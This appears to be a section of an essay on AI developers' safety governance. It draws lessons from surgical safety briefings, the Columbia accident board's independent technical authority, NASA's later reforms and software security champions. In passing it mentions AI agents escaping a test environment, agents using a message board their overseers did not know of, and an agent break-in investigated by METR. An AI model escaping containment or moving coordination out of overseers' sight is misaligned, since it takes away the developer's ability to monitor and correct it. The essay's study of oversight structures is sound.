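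Even so, this is better evidence for joint safety work than anything available for AI. The researchers also described how such work might save lives. At some briefings, teams discovered that they needed another implant or that the patient was taking blood thinners, while there was still time to act.

### What a launch review could borrow from surgery

The surgical studies suggest that a developer should pay more attention to the conversation than to the form. The engineer, the researcher and the youth policy manager could each be required to describe their main worry aloud to the head of product before the voice companion launches. If the developer only adds a page to its launch paperwork, it may see no significant reduction in harm, as happened with surgical deaths and complications in Ontario. The data scientists who filled in their templates afterwards, to show clients that they had complied,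 were already treating them as paperwork.

Veterans' hospitals also gave staff time to learn by closing the operating rooms for a day. This cost money, but nobody had to choose between the training and a patient. Responsible AI staff, by contrast, often complain that companies expect them to fit safety work around a schedule somebody else has set.

Measuring whether any of this worked would be much harder at an AI developer. One hernia repair is a lot like the next, and most serious complications appear within 30 days. Launches differ more, and dependence on the companion could take longer to develop. If a new briefing reduced the share of launches that cause a serious problem from 11% to 7%, the same improvement as in the eight hospitals, the developer would need about 800 launches before the change and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 launches a year,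 that would take 16 years.

### Safety staff paid by the programme they checked

The Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot air during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's structure and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

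Engineers knew about the impact while the Shuttle was in orbit and asked for photographs of the wing, but programme managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the astronauts were in danger, but they lacked the photographs that could have shown it. The Board criticised this, writing that "operations must be proved safe, rather than the other way around". Safety staff attended the important meetings but said little.

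One reason was that the Shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work at NASA's space centres and decided how much of it to buy, although the centres had their own safety offices. A safety manager who objected too often was therefore arguing with the programme that funded the work. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief advised the Shuttle's programme manager on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, which was supposed to be independent but covered work that was partly the chief's own.

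Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own analysis, and when they disagreed with the programme in a meeting, the programme nearly always had more information. *Columbia* suggests that giving safety staff only more distance from the product, or only more access to it, is not enough, because they were too close to the programme financially and too far from it technically.

Information also failed to reach the people in charge. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried emails about the foam, but the emails never reached the team managing the mission. Other engineers' 40-minute briefing on the damage became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. Similarly, the OpenAI leaders handling an outage in July 2026 did not know about the agents' message board.

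A reorganisation at Boeing may have made matters worse. The company had recently moved responsibility for analysing debris damage from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In a risk assessment, NASA had predicted that Boeing's moves would increase risk until the end of 2003. *Columbia*'s last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They used a model designed for debris about one four-hundredth the size of the foam. Developers that move safety staff between departments could also assess the risks of the move, and act on what they find.

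### An authority that owns the rules

Reviewers had told NASA much of this before. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety work elsewhere still relied on the programmes for funding. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and another review found in 1999 that safety staff still weren't independent enough.

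The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with more power than another group of advisers. The authority would set the Shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as abnormal and check for itself that a Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

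Exceptions mattered because the programme relied on them heavily. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had exceptions, known as waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Under the Board's proposal, the programme manager would have to request each waiver, whereas an adviser has to notice a bad one and object to it.

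An AI developer could apply this to its safety tests. A product manager who wanted to launch without a test, or with a score below the threshold, would need permission from someone whose budget and pay did not depend on the launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a small part of this power, since it decides whether the company's framework applies to a model. But the chief executive can release a model against its advice.

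The Board cited organisations with good safety records to support its proposal. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. Of the launches it was involved in, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Air Force and commercial launches may have used different rockets and had different budgets, either of which could affect how often they failed. The Board also chose its examples because they had succeeded. An organisation with an independent authority and a poor record would not have been on the list, so the comparison can't show how often such authorities work. The Board warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice.

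### How NASA responded

The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which NASA had appointed to check its response, found in January 2004 that the technical authority was still being planned. By June 2005, NASA had placed it in the chief engineer's office, outside the Shuttle programme's chain of command. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) decided that NASA's reorganisation plan met the Board's intent but called the actual changes "mixed". Some people inside NASA still opposed the new authority.

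NASA also rejected the Board's advice to give headquarters direct authority over the Shuttle programme's safety staff, because it didn't think the space centres' safety offices should report to headquarters. The task group sympathised with NASA, although this arrangement was close to the dependence that three earlier reviews had criticised.

Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, reported that seven of the group's 26 members were much less satisfied. In a separate annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) described managers who treated requirements as optional when the schedule was tight. At one design review, a senior manager said, "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody objected. NASA's new engineering and safety centre, set up to provide independent assessments, formally asked for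 a pause to examine the models of debris damage. NASA ignored the request, though the centre and others later carried out limited reviews.

The seven dissenting members acknowledged real improvements, and their dissent doesn't prove that the reforms failed. But their examples show why a new unit on an organisation chart is weak evidence that authority has changed. Someone studying an AI developer would learn more by asking what happened the last time its safety staff requested a delay.

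The Shuttle's later record is weak evidence on whether the reforms worked. On the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, the fuel tank again lost a large piece of foam, from a different place, according to BTW Media. NASA paused flights and redesigned the tank again. The Shuttle then flew safely until it retired in 2011, having made 22 flights in total after *Columbia*. NASA had lost two Shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss was already about 68%.

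More recently, Boeing's Starliner capsule returned from its first crewed mission in 2024 without its astronauts because of repeated propulsion failures. *La NASA publica un informe sobre la Starliner* (Wicho, 2026) describes NASA's report on the flight as unflattering to both Boeing and the agency. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly in Starliner again until 2028. One bad mission is not enough evidence that independent authority doesn't work, but it does show that an agency can still put a crew in danger after decades of advice on the subject.

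### Security representatives in engineering teams

Many software companies have a security representative, or "security champion", in each engineering team. This is usually an engineer who spends part of the week on security, reviews risky changes and calls in the central security team when necessary. Some responsible AI teams have copied the arrangement by assigning "point people" to product groups.

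Evidence that it works is mostly descriptive. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running survey of companies' security practices, records whether companies have such representatives but doesn't measure whether their products contain fewer flaws. There seems to be no published equivalent of the veterans' hospitals study that measures defects or repair times against a comparison group. Companies with a successful programme also have more reason to publicise it than companies that gave up.

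A count of flaws would be as misleading as a count of AI incidents, since a good representative would find more of them. Repair time is a better measure because it is counted from when somebody finds the flaw. But a team can still lower its average by postponing difficult work. If it repairs ten easy flaws in five days each and leaves five serious ones open, it can report an average repair time of five days. A fair comparison would include the open flaws and how serious they were. It would also account for which teams had representatives, since a team that volunteers one probably cares more about security already.

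AI developers could easily adopt this arrangement, because they are software companies and many of their safety problems are security problems. If an agent can escape from a test environment, an engineer can close the gap and check that the same escape no longer works. A representative on the voice companion's team could do less about users' dependence on it, because there is no quick way to test whether a fix has worked.

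### How AI development compares

| | Surgery | Spaceflight | Software security | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated procedures** | Thousands of similar operations | Few flights | Frequent releases and repairs | Frequent releases, but the models differ |
| **Countable outcomes** | Deaths and complications | Accidents, which are rare | Known flaws and repair times | Test failures; few reliable counts of harm |
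| **Stable technology** | Mostly | The same basic Shuttle for 30 years | Partly, since many types of flaw recur | No; major models change within months |
| **Outside inspection** | Researchers can often use patient records | Independent boards investigate major accidents | Outsiders can test many products themselves | Mostly on terms the developer agrees to |

Even a developer that measures carefully may not have enough data to judge a review process until it is using that process on models with abilities the old ones lacked. The Shuttle's managers, by contrast, had watched foam hit the same type of vehicle for 22 years without a disaster, and they took this as evidence that the strikes were safe.

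AI developers could change the last row of the table fastest. The Columbia board had access to emails, recordings of meetings and the programme's budget, so it could explain why the safety staff were silent. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covered the agents but left out most of the decisions people made. An investigation like the Columbia board's is also possible for AI incidents if the developer agrees to it or a government requires it.

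Some work at an AI developer resembles surgery more than a model release does. On-call staff handle many alerts, follow similar steps each time and often learn within days whether they were right. Evidence from operating rooms probably applies better to a short briefing between security and alignment staff about an alert than to a committee deciding whether to release a new model.
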